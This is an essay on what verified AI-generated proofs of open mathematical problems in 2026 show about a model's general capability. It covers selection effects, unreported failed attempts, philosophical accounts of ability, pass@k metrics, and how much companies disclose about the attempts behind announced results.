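# What one verified mathematical result shows about an AI model's general capability

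## What a verified proof establishes and what it leaves open

In 2026, AI models, the large programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics. An open problem is a question nobody has answered, and mathematicians accept an answer only with a proof, a chain of reasoning that derives the answer from agreed starting points. Experts or computers can check a proof, so a verified one is solid evidence that its theorem holds. For the same reason, companies and commentators often treat a proof as unusually solid evidence of how capable a model is. General capability is the ability to do many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, at a useful success rate. Whether a single proof is evidence about general capability depends on facts outside the proof, chiefly how often the system tried and what it tried.

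In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers. One of them proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the most famous problem in number theory, the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician quoted in Quanta's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) called the implications "staggering".

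On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that its truth puts the tightest possible limit on the gap between the number of primes below any given point and the number that mathematicians' formula predicts. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, could think of nothing in the history of mathematics remotely comparable to that autumn.

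### How people and programs verify a proof

For most of the history of mathematics, proofs have been verified by other mathematicians reading them. A journal sends a new paper to referees, who check the argument for gaps. OpenAI's Erdős result received a similar review in a companion paper, where nine leading mathematicians commented on its correctness and importance. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, without hesitation.

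Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) called this kind of reading "extremely labor intensive", and AI has added to the amount there is to read. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, complained to Quanta Magazine about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write a proof so precisely that a computer, rather than a human reader, checks every step. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the main reason to use Lean is Mathlib, a large library of already formalized mathematics on which new proofs can build. Mathematicians turned to Lean before AI models could write it. In 2021, Peter Scholze asked Lean users to validate a complicated new proof, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

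Lean's kernel is the small program at its core that accepts or rejects each proof. Course notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only component that anyone has to trust, and call everything else, including code from language models, "untrusted search". Kernels can have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend checking a proof with several checkers written by different people. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the hope that a bug in one will be missing from the others.

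The claim that a proof was "checked in Lean" still needs scrutiny. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem in ordinary words, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it does so without exploiting a flaw in Lean. Formal statements are easy to get wrong. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The code looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and can't be proved. A different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and a valid proof would then establish the wrong result. Of 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's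 main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers answers a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, and its code proves a corollary.

The Riemann proof passed all four tests. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions.

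All of these checks concern the statement and the proof, not the search that found the proof. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, writes that for software, once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters in principle, not its contents. How the proof was found matters even less. Alpöge's 17 million lines would pass every check whether Claude had produced them from a single prompt or as the only success after ten thousand failed runs. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays that Alpöge in fact spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt each. A Lean certificate does not show this difference.

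Verification also doesn't show that a result is new. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI model's proof for number 333 on Bloom's list. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. People also have to explain a proof after it is verified. Alpöge released no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres notes that the checks do not explain the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians spent the weeks after OpenAI's October release rewriting one of its number-theory proofs in ever simpler forms, until Barreto shortened it to three pages.

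### One proof from 1,000 sessions

The search that produced a proof matters when judging the system. Suppose a company starts 1,000 sessions on an open problem. A session is one continuous run of an AI system on a task, from the first prompt to the final output, and it may contain many ideas and many subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the job. In 999 sessions, the system runs out of budget, stops early, or writes an argument with a gap. In the remaining session, it writes a correct proof, which Lean accepts and the company publishes.

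If each session counts as one attempt at the problem, the attempt record, which lists every problem and attempt including the failures, has 1,000 entries and one success. The success rate is 0.1 percent for this problem, budget and setup. Someone who has only the published paper doesn't see the 999 failures, so the system appears to have solved a hard problem on its only attempt. This is a selection effect, the distortion that arises when people see only the successes.

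Suppose a rival company also runs 1,000 sessions on the problem, gets 900 correct proofs and publishes the shortest. Its system succeeds 900 times as often as the first company's. Yet each company has published one correct proof that passes the same checks, and nobody could rank the two systems by reading the proofs.

The company uses Lean both to verify the result and to find the one correct proof among the system's 1,000 attempts. Without a program that can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, someone would have to read 1,000 plausible manuscripts to find it. Because Lean does the checking, a low success rate costs little besides money, and a mathematician who wants the theorem has no reason to mind. But the rate matters to someone who wants to use the system for equally hard work that no program can check, because that person gets one output, and on these numbers it is almost certainly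 a bad one.

The count depends on what the company calls an attempt. It could treat the whole campaign as a single attempt and report one success out of one. It could also have used each of the 1,000 sessions on a different problem and solved one. The success rate would again be 0.1 percent, but the selection would now be among problems, so the public would hear about whichever problem the model happened to solve.

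### The argument, premise by premise

The case against reading general capability off a single proof runs as follows.

1. The public sees the result because it succeeded.
2. With enough attempts, even a low success rate yields some successes to publish.
3. General capability concerns success rates over many kinds of task.
4. So the result, taken alone, says little about general capability.

Premises 1 and 2 weaken the inference from the published proof to the system's success rate on that problem, and premise 3 weakens the inference from that problem to other tasks. The word "alone" matters because the same proof is far more informative when read with the record of the system's attempts.

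The argument starts from the premise that the proof is correct, because a good checker accepts only correct proofs. Random typing is not a plausible explanation for the proof. Just 100 characters drawn at random from an alphabet of fifty can come out in about 10¹⁷⁰ ways, and OpenAI's Erdős proof ran to 18 pages. A system with no mathematical ability would fail in as many sessions as anyone could pay for. One correct proof of an open problem therefore shows a real ability, in the sense of a success rate above zero on a task that had defeated people for decades.

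Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", and the results of 2026, taken together, support this. Any one of those results provides much less evidence than all of them together, but it gives no support to the view that AI is weak at mathematics.

Each premise can fail in a particular case, and each step in judging a capability claim tests one of them. Finding the attempts behind a result tests premise 1, that the public sees the result because it succeeded. Companies choose what to announce and when. Howlett (2026) reported in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that OpenAI timed the announcement of its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to the full public release of the model that found it. Epoch AI notes that companies have disclosed little about the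 experiments behind their most impressive results.

Premise 1 faces a serious objection in the Riemann case. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that for three decades people had named this problem in advance as the one to watch. With earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Yudkowsky argues that this doubt doesn't apply here. That is a good answer to selection among problems, but it doesn't address selection among sessions, and only the attempt record can show how much of that there was. A test that fixes both the problems and the number of attempts beforehand makes premise 1 false by design.

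The strength of premise 2 depends on the number of attempts, so testing it means calculating what one success shows given that number. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its most capable agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. That is a success rate of about 2.5 percent, which was enough to produce nine publishable results. If the team had tried only ten problems, nine successes would have been a rate of 90 percent.

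Whether premise 3 applies depends on the claim, so the claim needs to be stated exactly before any evidence is weighed. "This system can prove open problems" may mean only that it has done so once, in which case a single proof is enough to establish it and success rates on other tasks are irrelevant. If the claim does concern general capability, somebody has to work out what produced the success, because a success rate measures a model together with its tools, its budget and the people steering it, while the claim is usually about the model alone. It also matters whether success in mathematics carries over to other work. If it did so reliably, one kind of task could stand in for many, and premise 3 would be much weaker. Even within mathematics the link is loose. Epoch AI expects progress on Erdős problems to correlate at least somewhat with progress in mathematics generally, but adds that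 the inference "is not airtight".

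## Deciding which claim about capability is being made

When an AI model settles a famous conjecture, people say that it can solve open problems. Depending on what "can" means, this is one of at least four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs | What one verified proof contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model has solved an open problem. | One correct output, and good grounds for thinking that the model produced it | Everything needed, once the proof's origin is clear |
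| Rate | The model solves a stated share of a stated set of problems, at a stated cost. | The attempt record, with the budget and setup | A rate above zero, of unknown size |
| Reliability | The model succeeds so consistently that a user can count on a single attempt. | Many attempts with few failures | Very little, since a system that nearly always fails can produce the same proof |
| Breadth | The model does many other things of comparable difficulty. | Success rates on many kinds of task, some of them unfamiliar | Almost nothing without evidence that success carries over |

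A claim about a model's success rate has to state the limit evaluators set on its steps, time or money, because the rate changes with that limit. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raising the limit on hacking tests used to make little difference, because many models soon lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. The institute now sees evidence that the usual limits may lead evaluators to underestimate what models can do.

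Cost also makes low success rates easier to interpret. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for measuring the expected cost per success, which in the simplest case is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose each session in the example of the two companies cost $100. The company that got one proof from 1,000 sessions would have paid $100,000 for it, while its rival, which got 900, would have paid about $111 per proof.

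To claim that a model is reliable is to claim that it succeeds at a high rate, and longer tasks require a higher success rate at each step. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, describes a translator who runs a small risk of error in every sentence of a text. If the translator gets each sentence right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a text of 100 sentences will be free of errors only about 37 percent of the time. The risk accumulates in the same way over a long proof or a large program, unless someone catches the errors along the way.

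Reliability and breadth do not always go together. Kikkert gives the example of a learner driver who parks with full control on one occasion but could not park in most other conditions. A model could likewise be reliable on one family of geometry problems and useless outside it. It could also attempt almost anything but do none of it reliably.

### The hopeless darts player

Philosophers have long argued about whether doing something shows that one can do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses Anthony Kenny's 1975 example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny concludes that the player can't repeat the throw, because the player lacks the ability to hit the bullseye. If he is right, doing something does not entail having the ability to do it.

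A single failure can mislead in the same way. A good golfer who misses an easy putt presumably still had the ability to make it. Some philosophers therefore tie ability to a success rate. On a simplified version of Romy Jaster's view, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough share of the relevant situations, actual or possible, in which she intends to do the thing.

Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, rejects Kenny's verdict and defends the principle that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it. The example is Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in every thousand throws. Asked for the chance that Susie will be able to hit the bullseye on her next throw, people naturally answer 0.1 percent, the same as the chance that she will hit it. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, since everybody knows that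 Susie has no real control over where the dart goes.

This is probably the best philosophical argument for inferring ability from a success, but it doesn't extend to general capability. Mandelkern applies the principle only to a particular act at a particular time, and expects everyone to agree that doing something once doesn't show that a person can do it in general. So Kenny and Mandelkern disagree about whether Susie was able to hit the bullseye at three o'clock, but neither would conclude from that throw that she is good at darts.

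It is easy to slide from a claim about one success to a claim about general ability, and Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?* offers an explanation based on timing. After a fluke, a terrible darts player can say "I was able to hit the bullseye on that throw", and a listener has to concede the point. Before the throw, "I can hit the bullseye" would have been a strong claim about the player's control. Announcements of proofs always come after the success, when "the model was able to prove the conjecture" is true. A small change of tense turns this into "the model can prove conjectures like this", which needs evidence from other attempts.

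Boylan also imagines a dartboard with a million tiny numbered regions. A player who never misses the board knows that the dart will land in one of them, but could not credibly claim to be able to hit any particular one. Similarly, a company that gives a model several hundred open problems may have good reason to expect a few solutions without knowing which problems the model will solve. Anyone who then hears only about the solved problem may suppose that the model had been likely to solve it.

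### Reliable success when the model tries

In *What is it for a machine learning model to have a capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin require success across a range of tasks before they credit a model with a capability. They reject a naive test that needs only one success, on one task under one set of conditions. To show why, they imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every word or word fragment at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing anything a language model has written, so it could pass the naive test, even though hardly any claim about what it is able to do is true.

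Repeated success can also mislead. In the paper's example, Kevin sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels. He can recognise these vases but may know nothing about spotting forgeries. A failure may come from bad conditions, such as poor lighting for Kevin or a badly worded prompt for a model, rather than from a lack of ability.

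Their definition deals with all of this. A model is able to do X if, under some conditions, its output reliably succeeds across many tasks of that kind whenever the best explanation of the output is that the model was aiming at X. These conditions include the prompt, the tools and the settings for generating text. As shorthand, they say the model "tries" to do X, without assuming that it has intentions in the human sense.

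One proposed practical test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to check that its output changes only when the task changes in a way that matters. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24 and the model still answers 57, it was following the instruction rather than adding.

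On Harding and Sharadin's account, the company's one proof from 1,000 sessions clearly falls far short of reliable success. Suppose the system stopped early or never attempted a proof in 600 of the 999 failed sessions. Harding and Sharadin would exclude those sessions because the system wasn't trying. Even then, the success rate would be only one in 400, or 0.25 percent.

A high success rate on this one problem wouldn't be enough either, since the definition requires success on many tasks. A tester could add similar problems, including altered versions of the conjecture that are known to be false. A system that is aiming at proofs should respond differently to the false versions. If it argues for them just as confidently, the better explanation is that it was producing text that resembles a proof.

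If each session has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof and the sessions are independent, running 1,000 sessions and keeping whatever Lean accepts will produce a proof about 63 percent of the time. That rate belongs to a larger system than the model alone, though a defender of the company might argue that the definition allows any conditions under which the model does well. Harding and Sharadin themselves suggest that when the scaffold, the software around a model, becomes complex enough, it makes sense to treat the combination as a new model. The accurate claim would then be that the model, together with 1,000 sessions and a checker, solves this problem more often than not. A user who runs one session has a different system, which still succeeds only 0.1 percent of the time.

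### Why a proof is unlike a lucky throw

Kenny's example is weaker when the success is a proof. Susie can barely hit the dartboard, but she still gets a bullseye once in a thousand throws because a wild throw that reaches the board has to land somewhere. A random attempt has practically no chance of proving an open problem.

There are so many ways to fill a single line of text that chance is a poor explanation for even one success in a thousand sessions. Someone who learns about the 999 failures should therefore still believe that the system has a real ability. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 would be poor at darts, but it is remarkable on a problem that has defeated experts for decades.

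People also credit each other with abilities that usually fail. Turri argues in *Unreliable Knowledge* that someone can be unreliable at something and still be able to do it. Ted Williams, whom Turri calls the best baseball hitter ever, got a hit only about four times in ten in his best year. Alexander Ovechkin, the leading goal scorer in North American professional hockey from 2005 to 2010, scored on 269 of 2,159 shots, or about one in eight. Turri also describes an eleven-month-old who lets go of the couch and takes two steps. The baby is still a highly unreliable walker, but the steps show a real ability that has begun to develop.

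Mathematicians fit this pattern. Most of the ideas they try on a hard problem fail, but somebody who proves a famous conjecture after twenty years of failed attempts gets full credit, and nobody calculates their success rate. Holding 999 failed sessions against an AI model can therefore look like a double standard.

The argument works against anyone who attributes a published proof to chance. It establishes the existence claim, provided the system didn't copy the proof, and it shows that the success rate is above zero, but not how far above. The double-standard complaint is fair if someone uses the failures to deny that the system has any ability, but not if they use them to estimate how often it will succeed in future, as people routinely do with athletes.

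The sports examples depend on records of every attempt, which many announcements of AI results lack. We know that Ovechkin scored on one shot in eight because somebody counted all 2,159 shots. A film of one goal would have shown that he could score, but a far weaker player could have supplied a similar film. Turri considers the objection that Williams was reliable at getting a hit four times in ten, and replies that this only redescribes an ability that mostly fails. For a team choosing its players, though, the rate is the useful description, and a single hit could not have revealed it.

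Some achievements do require reliability. *Reliable Knowledge*, a reply to Turri, points out that winning a competitive darts tournament often requires hitting the intended mark repeatedly. Much ordinary work also depends on repeated success. An accountant who gets only one set of books in a thousand right has shown some grasp of accounting but is not reliable enough for the job.

The comparison with mathematicians also leaves out that a competent mathematician recognises most of their failed ideas and doesn't send them to a journal. Colleagues can therefore trust a finished manuscript much more than the author's success rate on ideas would suggest. In the example of the 1,000 sessions, some failures were arguments with gaps, and it took Lean to distinguish them from the proof. A system that solved the problem once and reported failure 999 times would have the same success rate, but it would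 be far more like the mathematician because a user could rely on the proofs it did hand over.

### Matching the claim to the decision

Which claim matters depends on what somebody has to decide. A government may want to know whether a model could help criminals break into computer networks. Irregular describes the conditions under which an attacker can tolerate a low success rate. There may be many systems to attack at once, and a failed attack may leave the target unchanged and still vulnerable. When retrying is easy and one success does harm, the best of many attempts is the right measure. Harding and Sharadin similarly note that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, any situation in which a model succeeds may be a concern.

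Some laboratories therefore have good reason to report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, in their tests of dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared how seven developers ran such tests. Anthropic reported pass@30 for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text, and pass@5 for a long virology test. OpenAI reported pass@12 for capture-the-flag exercises, but often just pass@1 when it tested whether a model could contribute to its own improvement. The institute found no mention of the method at Google DeepMind or Meta, and no reported tests of dangerous capabilities at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

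A more recent evaluation includes both an existence claim and a comparison of reliability. In July 2026, a joint team from UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. From that one success, the team concluded that the model "is capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when it is directed to do so and given initial access. The strongest models had completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and the team described them as solving the test more reliably.

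The word "capable" is justified here because one success in ten attempts is a serious finding when attackers can restart the system after every failure. Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model as often as they like. The team also reported the number of attempts, so readers who care about reliability can see that nine failed.

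Even for dangerous capabilities, the best result from many attempts is only part of what a risk assessment needs. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues against treating a completed test as direct evidence of risk, because a risk assessment must also establish how often the harmful event would happen and what its consequences would be. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a network with both, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and close the way in, so the attacker could no longer retry freely. Counting the best of many attempts would then overstate the danger.

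Searching for a proof with Lean has the same structure as the attacker's problem, except that success is beneficial instead of harmful. A company that wants a particular theorem can therefore judge a system by its best session, and then only has to decide whether the theorem is worth the $100,000.

When someone delegates work to a model and nobody checks it, the relevant measure is how often a single attempt succeeds, not how good the best session is. Imagine a hospital that has a model write one discharge letter per patient and sends the letters out unread. If the model writes a correct letter 10 percent of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts is correct (its pass@30) is about 96 percent, yet nine patients in ten get a letter with a mistake. The hospital needs evidence that the model has a very high success rate on single attempts at letters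 like the ones it sends. If it also wants to use the model for scheduling and billing, it needs evidence for those jobs too. A proof of a famous conjecture would not substitute for testing the model on any of these jobs.

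## Finding the attempts behind an announced result

Companies rarely publish a full record of the attempts behind a result. An outsider usually starts with a single announced proof and has to piece the record together from dates, cost figures and remarks in papers.

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, raised the matter in a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He gave the lecture on July 24, according to the University of Münster's *Looking back on ICM 2026* (2026), and published it as an essay in August. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) contains a deliberately vague conjecture that some AI tools will soon be able, at some expense and with some human supervision, to do some research-level tasks with some success rate. Depending on how modestly or boldly each "some" is specified, the conjecture ranges from a weak claim to one that would change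 the profession.

Tao thinks there is plenty of evidence about the various versions, but that most of it doesn't come from controlled conditions. In much of it, he writes, "successes are announced and failures are not". He says companies often leave out the number of attempts, how much people helped, how much computing power the work took, and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

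Tao was criticizing how results are reported, not arguing that AI is weak at mathematics. Most of the lecture asks what mathematicians should value if AI becomes good at research, and he tells his audience to assume that it will. He had made the same complaint in April, when he told Quanta Magazine, for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He also called them "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit". That skill is useful, but this kind of search produces many failures for each success.

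### Where failures disappear

The most obvious place to look for unreported attempts is the choice of problems, because a company can give a model hundreds of open problems and announce only the ones it solves. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten solutions. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2 percent. Nobody has confirmed the figure, so it is weak evidence, but people fall back on rumours when a company gives no number. Google DeepMind's 9 solutions to Erdős problems are more informative because the company also reported the 344 problems that its agent didn't solve.

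Failures can also go unreported when many people try the same problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that in January 2026 Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro, then a current OpenAI model, to solve Erdős problem 281. Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Anyone who had given the model the same problem and got a useless answer would have had little reason to report it. Each user knows only their own failures, so the public may hear only about successes even if every user is honest. The same can happen inside a company when several teams, or several versions of a model, work on a problem and one of them solves it.

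Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tried to recover some of these unreported failures by building a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. In January it showed a success rate of 1 to 2 percent, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems. That figure is now out of date, since it describes the models of that month, only weeks after the first autonomous solution that Tao confirmed. The true rate may have been even lower, because the database includes only the failures that somebody recorded. The database is still useful for correcting the impression people had at the time, when every new solution was widely shared online and few people heard about the failed attempts.

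The next level is the number of sessions on each problem. In the example, the company got one proof from 1,000 sessions on a single problem, so all the failures were at this level.

Each session may in turn contain many subagents and many abandoned ideas. OpenAI has said that 10,000 of its agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems in 88 hours, according to a headline in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Whether this counts as one success in 10,000 attempts depends on how the agents divided the work. If each agent worked alone on the whole problem and one happened to solve it, they were in effect 10,000 sessions with one success. If they worked together, with some proving small steps and others ruling out approaches, it would be wrong to count each agent as a separate attempt.

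Finally, a company can discard finished manuscripts before it publishes anything. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three proofs that OpenAI withdrew from its October release within days and 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. Their count would not include any manuscripts that OpenAI rejected before the release.

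### From one of one to one of thousands

The level at which attempts are counted can change the apparent success rate by a factor of thousands. Suppose a company picks 40 open problems. Two teams, each with its own model, run 25 sessions on every problem, and each session starts 10 subagents. One session produces a correct proof. The other sessions together produce 499 finished manuscripts, all with errors.

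| What counts as an attempt | Number of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole effort on the solved problem | 1 | 100% |
| One problem | 40 | 2.5% |
| One problem tried by one team | 80 | 1.25% |
| One finished manuscript | 500 | 0.2% |
| One session | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| One subagent | 20,000 | 0.005% |

Every row is true, so the company can announce that it set out to prove a conjecture and proved it, while a critic can reply that its systems failed 1,999 times out of 2,000.

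The right row depends on what the reader wants to do. A company deciding whether to pay for another campaign like this one needs the rate per problem. A mathematician who can run only one session needs the rate per session, and a journal editor who receives a finished manuscript from one of these systems needs the rate per manuscript. The rate per subagent is of little use because nobody receives a single subagent's output.

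It also helps to check who or what discarded the failed attempts. Output that a person or Lean had to reject belongs in the record, but bad ideas that the system dropped on its own don't count against it.

Reconstructing the record starts with the successful session: who wrote the prompt, how long the session ran, and whether anybody steered it. The next things to find out are how many other sessions the same team ran on that problem, and whether other teams or models tried it. The record should also include the list the problem came from and what happened to the other problems on it. Some of the answers may be in a statement about the paper's origin, in the files released with it, or in comments by outside mathematicians who saw the model's output. Where there is no answer, the entry should stay blank, and the blank should not be read as zero. Otherwise, a company that has said nothing about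 its failures looks better than one that has admitted to some.

If a company doesn't say how many attempts it made, its figures for computing use can sometimes show the maximum. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a company says it used 20 million tokens in total on a problem, and a serious session takes at least a million, it can't have run more than 20 serious sessions. This works only if the total includes failed sessions, because a figure for the successful session alone doesn't limit how many others there were.

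When a model is publicly available, outsiders can also rerun the prompt and count the failures. This gives a success rate for the final prompt, which may be better than the prompt the discoverer started with. Outsiders can't do this with a model that a company keeps private.

### What the companies disclosed

Four results from 2026 show how much the disclosures vary.

| Result | Problems tried | Sessions | Computing power | Failures |
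|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof (OpenAI, May) | No figure known | No figure known | No figure known | No figure known |
| Jacobian counterexample (Claude Fable 5, July) | No figure known | No figure known | No figure known | No figure known |
| 372 sets of results (OpenAI, October 6) | About 4,000 | One prompt to one agent for most results; number of runs per problem not known | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result | Roughly 3,600 problems without a published result; no breakdown known |
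| 3-SAT algorithm (Anthropic, October 16) | No figure known | No figure known | 14 million output tokens | No figure known |

There is no known public statement of how many parallel sessions were behind any of the four.

The unit distance disproof refutes Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances in the plane. OpenAI said the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not designed for mathematics, let alone for this problem, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). Outside mathematicians saw much of the successful attempt. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in an email that they found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning, took out the essential parts and rewrote them as a shorter proof. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, printed the email in *Checking the math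 behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*.

Thomas Bloom, who read the full output, thought that the model had succeeded partly through patience. Most people who worked on the conjecture had shared Erdős's belief that it was true and had tried to prove it, while the model kept extending known techniques in search of a counterexample. His account is useful evidence about the successful session, but it doesn't show how many equally patient attempts failed, or how many other conjectures OpenAI had tried to refute in the same way. Marcus complained that "we have a numerator but not a denominator", because nobody outside OpenAI knew how many prompts it had tried or how many had failed. Outsiders couldn't run the unreleased model, although The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that a mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result.

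Even less is known about the search behind the Jacobian counterexample, although the result is far easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to another point using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026, a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, showed that the conjecture is false.

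Tao explained the counterexample on his blog in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map fits on three lines. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. A patient student could check all this by hand.

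Tao also explains why blind search was very unlikely to find the map. Its formulas have degree seven, so its determinant could have had terms up to degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to be zero, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. So the model, or the person using it, had some way of narrowing the search. That is good evidence of ability, but it doesn't show how often such a search succeeds. Tao's post is about the mathematics, and he doesn't say how many sessions or tokens were used, or how many other people had given the conjecture to Fable or a rival model.

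Anthropic disclosed more about the 3-SAT algorithm. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Computer scientists had widely assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the worst-case time any method needs to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm.

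According to a short statement accompanying the paper, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input", and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement gives the date, the amount of work and a clear division between what the model did and what people did, which is more than most announcements provide. Fourteen million tokens is roughly ten million words, so the output could include many failed ideas.

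The statement doesn't give the number of sessions. If the 14 million tokens cover everything that Anthropic spent on 3-SAT, the model found the algorithm in at most a handful of long sessions, perhaps one. If they cover only the session that worked, there could have been any number of others. Anthropic also doesn't say which other problems it gave the model that month. It does say that an OpenAI model independently reached a similar result at about the same time. That makes it harder to believe that either company was extraordinarily lucky, but neither has reported how many attempts failed.

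### What the October release reveals about failures

OpenAI's release of October 6 is the only one of the four that includes a count of the problems tried. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing statistics on attempted problems, estimates of computing power and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The next day Marcus objected that outsiders had learned almost nothing about how the system worked. "We know nothing about the failure rate," he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026). He also wanted to know whether the model had produced each proof in one go or through repeated attempts with Lean checking the results. He said he wrote the piece in extreme haste before a flight.

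He was partly wrong about the failure rate. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results. A set may include supporting arguments and alternative proofs as well as the main finding, so the success rate should be calculated from the 372 sets, which gives about 9.3 percent. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 would give 18 percent, which is too high.

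Even that figure includes partial progress. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI reported that 63 percent of the 372 problems were fully solved and that special cases were solved for another 27 percent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or just under 6 percent of the problems tried. The difference matters because a reader who hears that AI "made progress" on a famous conjecture may assume that it is settled.

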